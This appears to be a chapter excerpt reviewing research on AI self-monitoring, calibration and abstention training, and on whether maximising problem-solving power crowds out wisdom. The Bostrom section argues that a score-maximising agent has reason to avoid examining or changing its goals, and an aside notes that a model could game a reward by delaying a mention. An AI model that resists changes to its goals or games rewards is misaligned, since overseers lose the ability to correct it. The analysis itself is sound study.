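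## What happens when AI agents pay for monitoring from the same budget?

Nobody can measure how much thinking a person does, so the experiments on people couldn't hold the total fixed. With a software agent, a researcher can count every call to a language model, cap the total, and change only the share that goes to control. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to this test so far.

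### A controller that uses up its workers' calls

Their agent's workers write proofs or programs, and the controller that directs them repeats a cycle of four stages, each of which can take several calls:

- *Assess*: it reads the workers' new outputs, judges how good they are, and rewrites a short summary of the run.
- *Propose*: it lists possible next steps. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't discard expensive ideas too early.
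- *Evaluate*: it weighs the options against the remaining budget and picks one.
- *Dispatch*: it writes instructions for the workers and chooses which earlier outputs they will see, or it stops and submits an answer.

The first stage is self-monitoring and the other three are metareasoning. All of them draw on the same allowance as the workers. If b<sub>t</sub> calls remain at the start of a cycle, the controller uses c<sub>t</sub> and the workers use w<sub>t</sub>, then the next cycle starts with

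b<sub>t+1</sub> = b<sub>t</sub> − c<sub>t</sub> − w<sub>t</sub>.

The comparison agent, which Dahal and colleagues call *direct control*, has the same workers and allowance but chooses each action in a single call after reading the run's full history. It still does some metareasoning, so the experiment compares more control with less.

Suppose each cycle launches four workers that use one call each. If control uses one call per cycle, a budget of 100 calls allows 80 worker calls. If a staged controller uses six calls per cycle, the same budget allows only 40, so the controller has to make each worker call about twice as useful to get the same total benefit.

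At the largest allowances the staged controller more than broke even. These allowances were 100 calls per problem on three reasoning tests and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and from watching it run. The table shows scores out of 100, with direct control first and staged control second:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
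| IMO ProofBench-Advanced (30 proofs) | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 visual puzzles) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (507 long problems) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench (200 programs) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Staged control scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but some of the differences are tiny. GPT-5.5 gained two problems out of 507 on LongCoT-mini and about 3 marks out of 210 on the proofs. If the two designs were equally good and the comparisons were independent, staged control would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all 12. The comparisons share models and tests, so that figure overstates the evidence. I would put more weight on the larger gains, such as the 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on LongCoT-mini.

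Staged control did worse than direct control when the allowance was smaller. On ProgramBench with 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 percent with staged control and 62.7 percent with direct control, a performance trade-off of about 6 points. With 1,200 calls, staged control was ahead by 67.2 percent to 65.3 percent. GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse with staged control at 400 calls. The threshold-budget model predicts this pattern.

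The trade-off was avoidable, though. Every agent in the study knew its allowance, so a designer could build one that uses direct control when it has 400 calls and staged control when it has 1,200. On these figures, that agent would match the better design at both allowances.

### How much of the gain comes from monitoring?

The two designs differ in how they use memory as well as in the amount of control. The staged controller works from a short summary and looks up older outputs when it needs them, while direct control rereads the whole history. On the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, that history grew to more than a million characters, while the staged controller's summary stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. Language models have trouble finding what matters in very long texts, so the summary may have helped as much as the stages did. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the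 summary and the access to memory together, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the effects.

Equal numbers of calls also don't mean equal computation, because a call that takes in a million characters needs far more computation than one that takes in ten thousand. The comparison could therefore be unfair to either design, depending on the run.

Direct control also often stopped early. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, it used about 216 of its 1,200 calls (18 percent), while staged control used between 89 and 101 percent across the three models. (Usage can exceed 100 percent because workers that start within the limit may finish after reaching it.) Someone who pays for each call might prefer a score of 63.7 percent for 216 calls to 71.5 percent for more than a thousand. But if unused calls have no value, stopping at 216 is a metareasoning error, and better control should get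 credit for avoiding it.

Working longer doesn't fully explain staged control's gains. With Opus 4.8, direct control went from 376 calls to 768 as its allowance grew, but its score rose by less than 3 points. Staged control gained more than 10 points over the same range.

There is some direct evidence that the monitoring was good. Each worker rated its confidence in its own output, and the controller separately judged the same outputs. Dahal and colleagues measured how often each rating placed a correct candidate above an incorrect one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the workers' confidence scored 0.55 and the controller's verdict 0.88. So a current model was barely better than guessing at rating a proof it had just written, but could judge that proof quite well in the separate role of controller. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.5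 and Opus 4.8, and nearly vanished for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

A good verdict only helps if it affects the final choice. The chance of success is the chance that a run produces a correct answer, multiplied by the chance that the agent then submits it. Staged control mostly improved the chance of producing a correct answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of runs that contained a correct proof rose by 20 percentage points. The chance of submitting a correct answer improved less consistently. On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, the staged controller's final choice beat a random pick among its most developed candidates by 11 points, compared with 3 for direct control. On LongCoT-mini with Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, direct control chose slightly better.

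In one area, the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, staged control did worse than direct control even with the largest budget. From a preliminary look at the runs, Dahal and colleagues suspect that further checking led the agent to change answers that were already right. If so, a bigger budget wouldn't help, because the agent would have more calls in which to abandon a correct move.

### Monitoring that the agent ignores

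Monitoring can also take up part of an agent's neural network. A network has a limited number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, and those used for monitoring can't be used for anything else.

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested this on very small agents that learned by trial and error to find food and avoid predators. Xie gave them three monitoring modules. One estimated the agent's confidence and surprise, another predicted the agent's internal state five steps ahead, and the third produced a sense of how much time had passed, which adjusted how far the agent looked ahead. Training rewarded the first two modules for predicting well. The agent received all three modules' outputs as extra inputs that it could use or ignore.

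The modules didn't help. Xie trained each design 20 times from different random starting points and counted the food eaten per death. In the basic environment, the agents scored 0.75 with the modules and 0.74 without them. The modules also gave no significant benefit with longer training or in a harder version with poisoned food and predators that changed their behaviour.

This was because the agents had learned to ignore the modules. In a run that Xie examined closely, the confidence signal stayed near 0.47 for 10,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.002. When Xie shifted the signal by 0.5, the agents' choices hardly changed. The modules computed their outputs from the agent's internal state, so the outputs contained no information that the agent couldn't already get directly from that state.

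Xie then rewired the agents so that they couldn't bypass the modules. Low confidence now made an agent explore more during training, surprise triggered communication between parts of the network, and the predictions of its own state went straight into the part that chose actions. Xie compared the designs in the harder environment after 50,000 steps:

| Design | Parameters | Food per death |
|---|---|---|
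| Modules as optional inputs | about 37,400 | 0.90 |
| Modules wired into decisions | about 38,400 | 1.08 |
| No monitoring | about 26,700 | 1.03 |
| No monitoring, larger network | 38,649 | 1.18 |

The agent with wired-in monitoring modules outperformed the agent with optional ones by 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.06). If the two designs were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time. The wired-in design outperformed the agent without monitoring by only 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.67), which could easily be due to chance.

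The last row of the table, the *parameter-matched control*, is the fairest comparison for a question about limited resources. The wired-in modules add about 11,700 parameters to the agent without monitoring. To test how the agent would do with those parameters in its main network instead, Xie removed the modules and enlarged the network until the totals were about equal. The larger network scored highest, though its lead over the wired-in design was also not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

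So the experiment tests whether monitoring helps agents more than other uses of the same parameters, and finds no sign that it does. But it can't show that monitoring was a net loss. With 20 runs per design, each of these comparisons is uncertain by roughly 0.6 standard deviations in either direction, enough to hide a useful benefit or a moderate harm. The agents were also about a million times smaller than an ordinary language model, and their environment had few situations where tracking their own uncertainty would help. I would still take the diagnosis from this experiment, since it doesn't depend on the close comparisons. Monitoring can work in the narrow sense that its predictions improve with training, and still not help the agent because no decision depends on them.

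### Training that rewards only right answers

Most language models that reason at length before answering have been trained with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" therefore earns the same as a wrong answer, so even a model with a one in ten chance of guessing right does better on average by guessing. This incentive exists because the reward doesn't depend on whether the model knows its limits, not because computation is scarce.

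*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should, using more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight, which a good response would point out. Two reasoning models gave 24 percent fewer appropriate refusals, on average, than the ordinary models they were trained from. Refusals also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

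The researchers also varied how long the reasoning models could think, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With more tokens, the models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but they refused about as often as before on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. If the models had been skipping self-monitoring to save tokens, they should have done more of it when given a higher limit. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

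The models' written reasoning often expressed doubt, but they gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing number. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* reports a similar result from a test called MIRROR, in which 16 models from eight laboratories had signals about their own reliability but failed to act on them. These models resemble Xie's agents, except that a person can see the unused signal in the models' written reasoning.

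The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so its scores are a poor guide to what today's best models do, but the underlying problem persisted in newer small models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were again worse at declining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in the ordinary versions. Size may help, since *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models tended to decline more reliably, although Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no effect of size among ordinary models.

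Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the models wasted a lot of computation on questions they should have declined to answer. The models detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning anyway. People in a parallel experiment spent about the same time on answerable and unanswerable questions.

The researchers therefore designed a reward for reinforcement learning that discourages reasoning past that point. If a piece of reasoning has *n* sentences and first mentions the missing information in sentence *k*, the reward is

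0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Suppose a model notices in sentence 5 that the dog's weight is missing. It earns 0.625 if it declines after 20 sentences and about 0.917 if it declines after 6. A model could cheat by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that the models mostly shortened what came after the mention.

Four small models trained this way declined to answer roughly 15 to 18 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, and their reasoning became 44 percent shorter on average. Self-monitoring in these models saved far more run-time computation than it used, because an agent that detects it can't succeed can stop.

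A simpler reward, which counted a correct refusal as a right response and ignored length, also made the models decline more often, and it reduced accuracy by only 2 points. This is good evidence that the original reward caused the problem, because the same models, with no added parameters, got better at declining once training rewarded it.

### Declining more is not the same as knowing more

A model can raise its score on unanswerable questions just by declining more questions of every kind. For example, *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, of which the percentages imply about 700 were answerable. Extra training in declining raised the model's correct refusals from about 107 to 268 out of 300, but its right answers fell from about 344 to 159 out of 700. The original model had correctly answered many of the questions that the retrained model declined.

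If a right answer and a correct refusal count equally, the original model scores 451 and the retrained one 427. The retrained model would be the better one only if wrong answers were harmful enough. It had become more reluctant to answer, but not much better at telling which questions it could answer.

This trade-off between two kinds of mistake exists for any imperfect monitor, however large the budget. To test whether a model has gained self-knowledge, researchers have to ask for its confidence and compare that with how often it is right. A model is *calibrated* if about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct.

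### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and changed the reward to

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (q − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))².

A wrong answer now scores −0.64 if given with 80 percent confidence and −0.01 if given with 10 percent. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. On average, the model scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 if it reports 100 percent confidence and 0.36 if it reports 60 percent.

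Under this reward, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence to get a perfect calibration score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Other scoring rules can favor the deliberately wrong answer. With a logarithmic penalty for miscalibration, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A badly chosen reward can therefore make accuracy and self-knowledge conflict even when the task doesn't require it.

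On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the new reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for a model trained only for correctness. On mathematics, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy was again almost the same. The method carried over only partly to unfamiliar kinds of questions, where the gap was still 0.21, less than half that of the model trained only for correctness.

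The improvement raised the average answer length at run time from 92 tokens to 249, mostly because the model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues had it skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and the gap rose to 0.09. So most of the improvement took 21 extra tokens, and the last part took another 136. Whether the last part is worthwhile depends on what else the tokens could be used for. The model trained only on correctness could answer the question more than twice with 249 tokens.

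Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, are less optimistic about combining the two goals in one reward. They confirmed that training only for correctness makes models overconfident. It raised one model's average confidence from about 88 percent to more than 98 percent, far above its accuracy. They also proved that the two goals conflict when training an overconfident model whose confidence comes from the same probabilities as its answers and tends to be higher for correct ones. Making correct answers more likely then also raises confidence, while improving calibration requires lowering it.

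This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' result because the two concern different things. Damani and colleagues show that the highest reward goes to the answer most likely to be right, given with an honest confidence. Ma and colleagues describe the direction of a single training step. A conflict during training can slow it down or lead to a worse result, but it doesn't mean that no model can be both accurate and calibrated.

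In practice Ma and colleagues did find a loss. On a contest with 30 difficult problems, the combined reward reduced accuracy from 40.0 to 32.8 percent. Across five sets of mathematics problems the picture is milder:

| Training | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, confidence read from the model's probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, confidence stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 |
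| Combined reward, confidence stated in words | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards, confidence stated in words | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The combined reward scores 3.9 points below the best correctness-only result. But about 3 of those points seem to come from asking the model to state its confidence, since the correctness-only model also did worse when it had to do so. Compared with the correctness-only model under that same requirement, the combined reward lost only 0.9 points, the same loss Damani and colleagues had found on their own questions.

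The last row of the table shows Ma and colleagues' solution. The reward for correctness adjusts only the reasoning and the answer, and a separate reward adjusts only the confidence that follows. They set the confidence target by having the model attempt each problem several times. If it is right in five attempts out of eight, the target is close to 62.5 percent, adjusted for whether that particular attempt was right. This method recovered the lost accuracy and slightly improved calibration. It used the same model with 8 billion parameters, so the earlier loss came from the training method rather than the network's limited capacity.

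Later work also uses the confidence to improve the answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method in which the model learns most from surprises, such as a confident mistake or an unexpected success, and reports improvements in both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) reports gains in both from training a model on the difference between its predicted and actual success, including on an agent task with many turns. If these results hold for the largest models, they will suggest that the overconfidence of the 2025 reasoning models was a side effect of one popular reward.

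Longer reasoning doesn't always improve a model's self-monitoring. Damani and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yoon and colleagues in which slow thinking made models' stated confidence more accurate, and work by Mei and colleagues in which deeper reasoning sometimes made models more overconfident. How a model uses the extra reasoning probably depends on what its training rewarded.

### Teaching a model what reasoning is worth

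A reward can also put a price on thinking. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, adapted the value of computation for this purpose. They scored a piece of reasoning by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a charge for its length:

log(probability with the reasoning) − log(probability without it) − 0.1 × log(number of tokens).

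Suppose a model would give the right answer 50 percent of the time without reasoning, 90 percent of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning, and 92 percent of the time with 200 tokens. Using natural logarithms, the shorter reasoning scores about 0.13 and the longer about 0.08. The longer reasoning scores lower because the penalty for the extra 100 tokens is larger than the benefit from the small gain in accuracy.

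De Sabbata and colleagues had each model write four pieces of reasoning for every training question, then trained it on the best-scoring one that led to the right answer. Three small models trained this way matched the accuracy of earlier methods with 20 to 37 percent fewer tokens. Llama 3 8B, for example, reached 64.4 percent accuracy with 96 tokens per answer, compared with 63.9 percent with 120 tokens under an earlier training method.

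The models from 2024 are obsolete, but the way they split the work between training and run time is still instructive. The formula needs the correct answer, so it can be used only during training, not while solving a new problem. At run time the model just follows the habits it learned, as the letter-sorting machine followed its ready-made sequence.

### Three causes that look alike

Each of these experiments could produce the same headline, that a more capable agent monitors itself worse or that monitoring makes an agent less capable. The causes differ, and so do the remedies:

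| Cause | Clearest case | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and solving share a run-time budget | Staged control with Opus 4.8 at 400 calls | A larger allowance, or lighter control on short runs |
| Monitoring and solving share a network's capacity | Suspected in Xie's agents, but not established | A larger network, or monitoring that decisions depend on |
| The training reward ignores monitoring | Reasoning models that answer unanswerable questions | Credit for correct refusals and accurate confidence |

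Only the first two come from limited computation, and a researcher can tell the three apart by changing one thing at a time. If more calls or tokens make the problem disappear, the run-time budget was too small. If they leave it unchanged or make it worse, as they did in *AbstentionBench*, the problem has another cause. Training a larger network with the same reward tests whether the cause is a shortage of capacity, and training the same network with a different reward tests whether it is the reward.

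The causes can also combine. A model whose training rewarded only correct answers may judge its own work badly, so a controller built on it needs more calls to get a judgment reliable enough to act on. Part of the computation that today's agents use for monitoring may therefore result from how their makers trained them. Nobody seems to have repeated Dahal and colleagues' comparison with models trained for accurate confidence, which would show how far the break-even point falls below 1,200 calls.

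## Does maximising problem-solving power crowd out wisdom?

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence can improve its self-monitoring because each answer is either right or wrong, so training can compare the model's confidence with the result. Much of wisdom, including questioning one's aims and noticing harm outside the task, has no set of correct answers to check against, and an agent can do both well without raising its score.

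Suppose a program plans delivery routes and earns a point for every minute it saves. If it rechecks a route and finds a closed bridge, it avoids a detour and earns points. It earns nothing for detecting that its fastest route sends lorries past a school as the children arrive, and it loses points if it chooses a slower route. It also can't raise its score by assessing whether the company should promise delivery by nine o'clock at all, whatever it concludes.

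Johnson and colleagues make a similar distinction. Some metacognition, such as checking one's reasoning, improves performance on well-structured tasks with clear standards of accuracy. Another kind, which they call *perspectival metacognition*, is for problems where viewpoints conflict and may have no common scale.

An agent can keep checking its work without questioning its aim. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it might keep testing whether there really are 32 for as long as it has nothing better to do. Each test makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded, but doesn't help it judge whether anyone needs the paperclips.

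### What a score-maximiser leaves out

In the earlier model of a fixed budget, an agent with T = 4 seconds, a solving rate of k = 0.1 and an improvement of l = 0.02 per second of metareasoning does best with no metareasoning. The first moment of it changes the quality of the answer at a rate of

e<sup>−kT</sup> × (lT − k) = 0.67 × (0.08 − 0.1) = −0.013 per second.

An agent that cares only about the score therefore does no monitoring. Suppose a second agent also values each second of monitoring at 0.03, because monitoring might reveal harm that the score leaves out. This agent does best with about 0.6 seconds of monitoring. Its score falls by 0.013, from 0.330 to 0.317, but the monitoring is worth 0.018 to it. Both agents have the same machine and budget, so they behave differently only because they maximise different things. The limited budget is why the second agent has to give up some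 of its score.

Monitoring in this example still speeds up solving, so even the score-maximiser would do some if it had more than 5 seconds. Reflection on aims may not speed up anything. In that case *l* is zero, and no budget is large enough to make it worthwhile for the score alone. The table shows what happens if an agent spends one second on such reflection:

| Budget (seconds) | Score lost | Does a score-maximiser reflect? | Does an agent that values the second at 0.03? |
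|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.070 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.014 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0.000005 | No | Yes |

Even with 100 seconds, when the reflection would take up very little of the available time, a strict score-maximiser leaves it out. Extra computation gives this agent no reason to act more wisely, because reflecting still doesn't raise its score.

Lost time may be the smaller problem. If there is a 1 percent chance that reflection would lead the agent to decide the task isn't worth doing, reflecting lowers its expected score by about 0.01, roughly two thousand times as much as the lost second does at the largest budget. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. A score-maximiser might therefore avoid examining its aims even if doing so took no computation. Good's theorem about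 free information doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the agent will use what it learns to serve the same goals.

Selection for a high score is less exact than deliberate maximisation. Consider a designer who compares an agent that reflects for one second with an agent that doesn't, scoring each by its chance of solving a problem. If the agents have 4 seconds per problem, the designer would need to test each on about 330 problems for the expected gap in scores to be twice its standard error. If they have 100 seconds, the designer would need about 17 million. Reflection that takes a small share of the available time could therefore survive because nobody notices the lower score, though it could also disappear by chance. But if reflection makes the agent abandon 1 percent of its tasks, the designer could detect the loss with about 400 problems. Selection on score would thus tend to remove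 reflection mainly when it changes what the agent does.

Limited resources can also lead an agent to drop goals it already has. Bostrom points out that if part of an agent's goals takes a lot of storage or processing and will rarely affect a decision, the agent has a reason to delete it. Suppose the route planner has a rule for floods, stored in memory that could otherwise earn 0.01 points a day. The rule matters once in a thousand days, when it prevents harm that the program counts as 5 points. The rule is therefore worth only 0.005 points a day on average, and the program does better by its own standards without it. Here the shortage of memory crowds out the rule, since the program does count the harm and would keep the rule if it had memory to spare.

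### Does examining one's aims count as intelligence?

Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out judging whether the ends are any good. His example is a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future suffering except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, although he minds the agony as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. He could be very good at scheduling all his painful operations for Tuesdays. Parfit considers the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the preference needn't make the man unintelligent.

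Maximising intelligence, as Bostrom defines it, gives an agent no reason to examine its final aims unless doing so helps to achieve them. He also sees no general reason for an agent to seek knowledge that is useless for its goals. His *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, so that nearly every combination of the two is possible. High intelligence therefore neither guarantees wisdom nor excludes it. For example, if an agent's final goal were to become compassionate, its skill at planning would help it to examine and change its other aims.

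The thesis is about which combinations are possible. It allows that a very limited mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, but it doesn't cover how much performance an agent with a fixed amount of computation would have to give up to reflect.

Other people use "intelligence" more broadly, to include judging which ends are worth pursuing. By that standard, Parfit's man lacks some intelligence, and an agent that skips reflection to raise its score gives up one part of intelligence for another. Maximising intelligence would then require some reflection by definition. But time is still limited under the broader definition, so a route planner that spends a second questioning its aims has one second less for finding routes.

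### Wisdom as part of competence

Johnson and colleagues argue that even a capable agent needs wisdom. In their view, its purpose is to handle *intractable* problems, which analytic methods can't solve. A problem may be intractable because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the situation is unlike any in the past, or because finding the best answer would take too much computation. A mind with limited computation constantly faces problems of the last kind.

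On their account, wise people combine object-level and metacognitive strategies. Object-level strategies produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal methods such as a medical risk score. These strategies often give conflicting advice, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. People use metacognitive strategies to find the information that object-level strategies need, choose between those strategies when they conflict, and check that the result makes sense.

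One of their examples is Daphne, a leading cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether the colleague's knowledge applies to such an unusual case, and accepts his view. This takes time that she could spend applying her usual methods, but those methods don't fit the case. Her humility makes her a better doctor by the ordinary standard of treating patients well.

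Johnson and colleagues suggest that even concern for other people can be a good strategy, because people often deal with the same partners repeatedly and have reputations to protect. If the parents at the school could get the lorries banned from the road, a route planner that ignored them would eventually lose points.

Whether selection for score favours wisdom then depends on which problems the agent is scored on. Suppose one second of reflection lowers the score by 0.014 on familiar problems, as in the 20-second row of the table, but raises it by 0.3 on unfamiliar problems, which the agent's usual method doesn't fit. Reflection then raises the average score if more than about 4.5 percent of the problems are unfamiliar. If only 2 percent of the designer's test problems are unfamiliar, selection will work against reflection, even if 10 percent of the problems the agent meets later are unfamiliar.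 Some of the apparent conflict between wisdom and problem-solving power may therefore come from tests with too few unfamiliar problems.

Broader tests may still not be enough. Johnson and colleagues observe that training usually rewards a model's outputs and not its reasoning, so a model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely. They suggest asking the model for its strategy as well as its answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. This would give reflection its own value in training, much like the 0.03 in the example, as long as somebody can recognise a good strategy.

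Their article argues mainly by analogy with human psychology, and it does not settle where wise metacognition would bring too little benefit to justify the computation. Human metacognition, it suggests, serves largely to economise on scarce mental resources, so an AI with far more computation might rationally put much more effort into its decisions than people do. But computing costs money, which could push AI towards the same shortcuts people use.

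The argument from competence seems strong for humility, seeking advice and noticing that a method doesn't fit, because all of these help an agent achieve its existing aims. It is weaker for avoiding harm to people who can't affect the score. If the parents can't get the lorries banned, the planner needs some other reason to care about their children.

### Wisdom that takes little computation

Johnson and colleagues describe an agent that reflects as it works. People also use the word "wise" for good judgement that takes little thought at the time. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an entry in an essay competition on automating wisdom, defines wisdom as the ability to form good views on important topics by intuition.

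The essay's main example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. A neural network trained on a huge number of games suggests promising moves almost instantly, and a search then works through how the game might continue. The essay compares wisdom to the network and careful reasoning to the search. Without the network's suggestions, there would be far too many continuations to search. This kind of wisdom therefore helps an agent solve problems with limited computation, and uses very little computation itself.

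Much of wisdom is the stored result of past thinking or trial and error, often by other people. In the Amazon, for example, traditional cooks grate and wash bitter manioc root and let it stand before cooking it. This removes cyanide that could otherwise poison them over many years. Cooks can follow the process without knowing any chemistry because earlier generations already found a safe method.

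Stored wisdom is less useful when it doesn't fit present conditions. If the cook moves to a place where people grow a harmless variety, the old method wastes her time, and she can't learn this from the recipe. To find out, she would have to question the method, which takes fresh thought and could be dangerous if she gets it wrong. Intuitions are hard to question in this way because, as the essay notes, people often can't say why they hold them, and any reasons they give may be made up afterwards. The essay's main concern is that humans couldn't check an AI's intuitions, but an agent would have the same difficulty checking its own.

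So an agent can be wise in this sense while doing almost no self-monitoring. This kind of wisdom needs little computation because it leaves out the scrutiny that would use up the agent's limited supply. The agent still has to set aside some computation to decide when its inherited rules no longer apply.

### Are clever people wiser?

More intelligent people do slightly better on tests of wisdom, whereas we might expect them to do worse if problem-solving ability crowded out wisdom in people. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) combined 56 correlations between intelligence and wisdom from 17 samples and found an average of 0.115. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone of above-average intelligence has about a 54 percent chance of being wiser than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

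The result depends on how researchers measure wisdom. Some use questionnaires in which people describe themselves, while others set a task and have raters judge the answers:

- The *Berlin wisdom paradigm* poses hard questions about life, such as what to consider if a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Raters look for knowledge about life, tolerance of different values and awareness of uncertainty.
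- The *Bremen wisdom paradigm* asks people to think aloud about themselves, including their weaknesses, the reasons for their behaviour and what they would like to change.
- The psychologist Igor Grossmann's measure of *wise reasoning* has people read about a conflict, for instance in a letter to an advice column, and predict how it will develop. Raters look for signs that they take other people's perspectives, expect change, recognise the limits of their knowledge and look for compromise.

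| Measure of wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin paradigm | 0.224 | 0.168 to 0.280 |
| Bremen paradigm | 0.078 | −0.032 to 0.187 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning | 0.046 | −0.014 to 0.107 |
| All questionnaires | 0.034 | −0.046 to 0.113 |

Only the Berlin paradigm has a clear link with intelligence, possibly because it gives credit for knowledge as well as judgement. The Bremen paradigm comes closest to measuring self-reflection, and its correlation with intelligence is too small to distinguish from zero.

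Dong and colleagues also found that wisdom correlated more strongly with tests of accumulated knowledge, such as vocabulary (0.213), than with tests of reasoning about unfamiliar material (0.065). This fits the idea that wisdom is partly the stored result of past thinking. But living longer doesn't seem to be enough to acquire it, since wisdom's correlation with age was only 0.042.

These numbers are rough because scores on different wisdom tests usually correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4, so a person can score high on one and low on another. In *How to measure wisdom*, people who were better at inductive reasoning scored higher on one wisdom questionnaire and lower on another. Like the exam scores of Ana and Ben, the correlations can't rule out a trade-off within each person.

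### Do clever people see their own biases?

Studies of the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others, test self-scrutiny more directly. In *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) gave people short descriptions of common biases, such as judging a decision by its outcome, and asked them to rate how prone they and the average person were to each one. People rated themselves as less prone than the average person to every bias. Higher cognitive ability didn't reduce this blind spot and, if anything, went with a larger one.

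A magazine article presented this as evidence that clever people are more prone to bias. A forum post about it, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that West and colleagues had said most biases tend to be weaker in people with higher ability; the blind spot was an exception.

West and colleagues also gave people tasks that reveal the biases themselves, to check whether clever people are right to think themselves less biased. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that cognitive ability was also generally unrelated to performance on those tasks, so the cleverer participants' higher opinion of themselves seems to have had little basis.

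The link between ability and a larger blind spot is uncertain, though. Mandel and colleagues report that *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) found no relation between the size of the blind spot and verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, and a small negative relation with maths scores. The two studies asked about different kinds of bias, and both relied on self-reported test scores.

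The blind spot may also come partly from the way researchers ask about it. In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, 653 adults rated the average respondent's bias at 4.73 on a seven-point scale and their own at 4.20. But they had just read that people in general show these biases, which gave them good reason to rate the average person highly while leaving them free to decide about themselves. Consistent with this explanation, their ratings of themselves varied more than their ratings of others. If the explanation is right, part of the blind spot reflects a sensible reading of the question rather than a failure of self-knowledge.

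Studies of *myside bias*, the tendency to favour one's own side of an argument, don't rely on self-ratings. In a typical task, people list arguments for and against a position they hold, and tend to list more for it. Stanovich (2013) reports that across many such tasks, the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. Clever people are therefore about as likely as anyone else to neglect the case against their own views, so cleverness doesn't seem to increase self-scrutiny. The studies also give little sign that cleverness reduces self-scrutiny, which would make clever people more one-sided than others.
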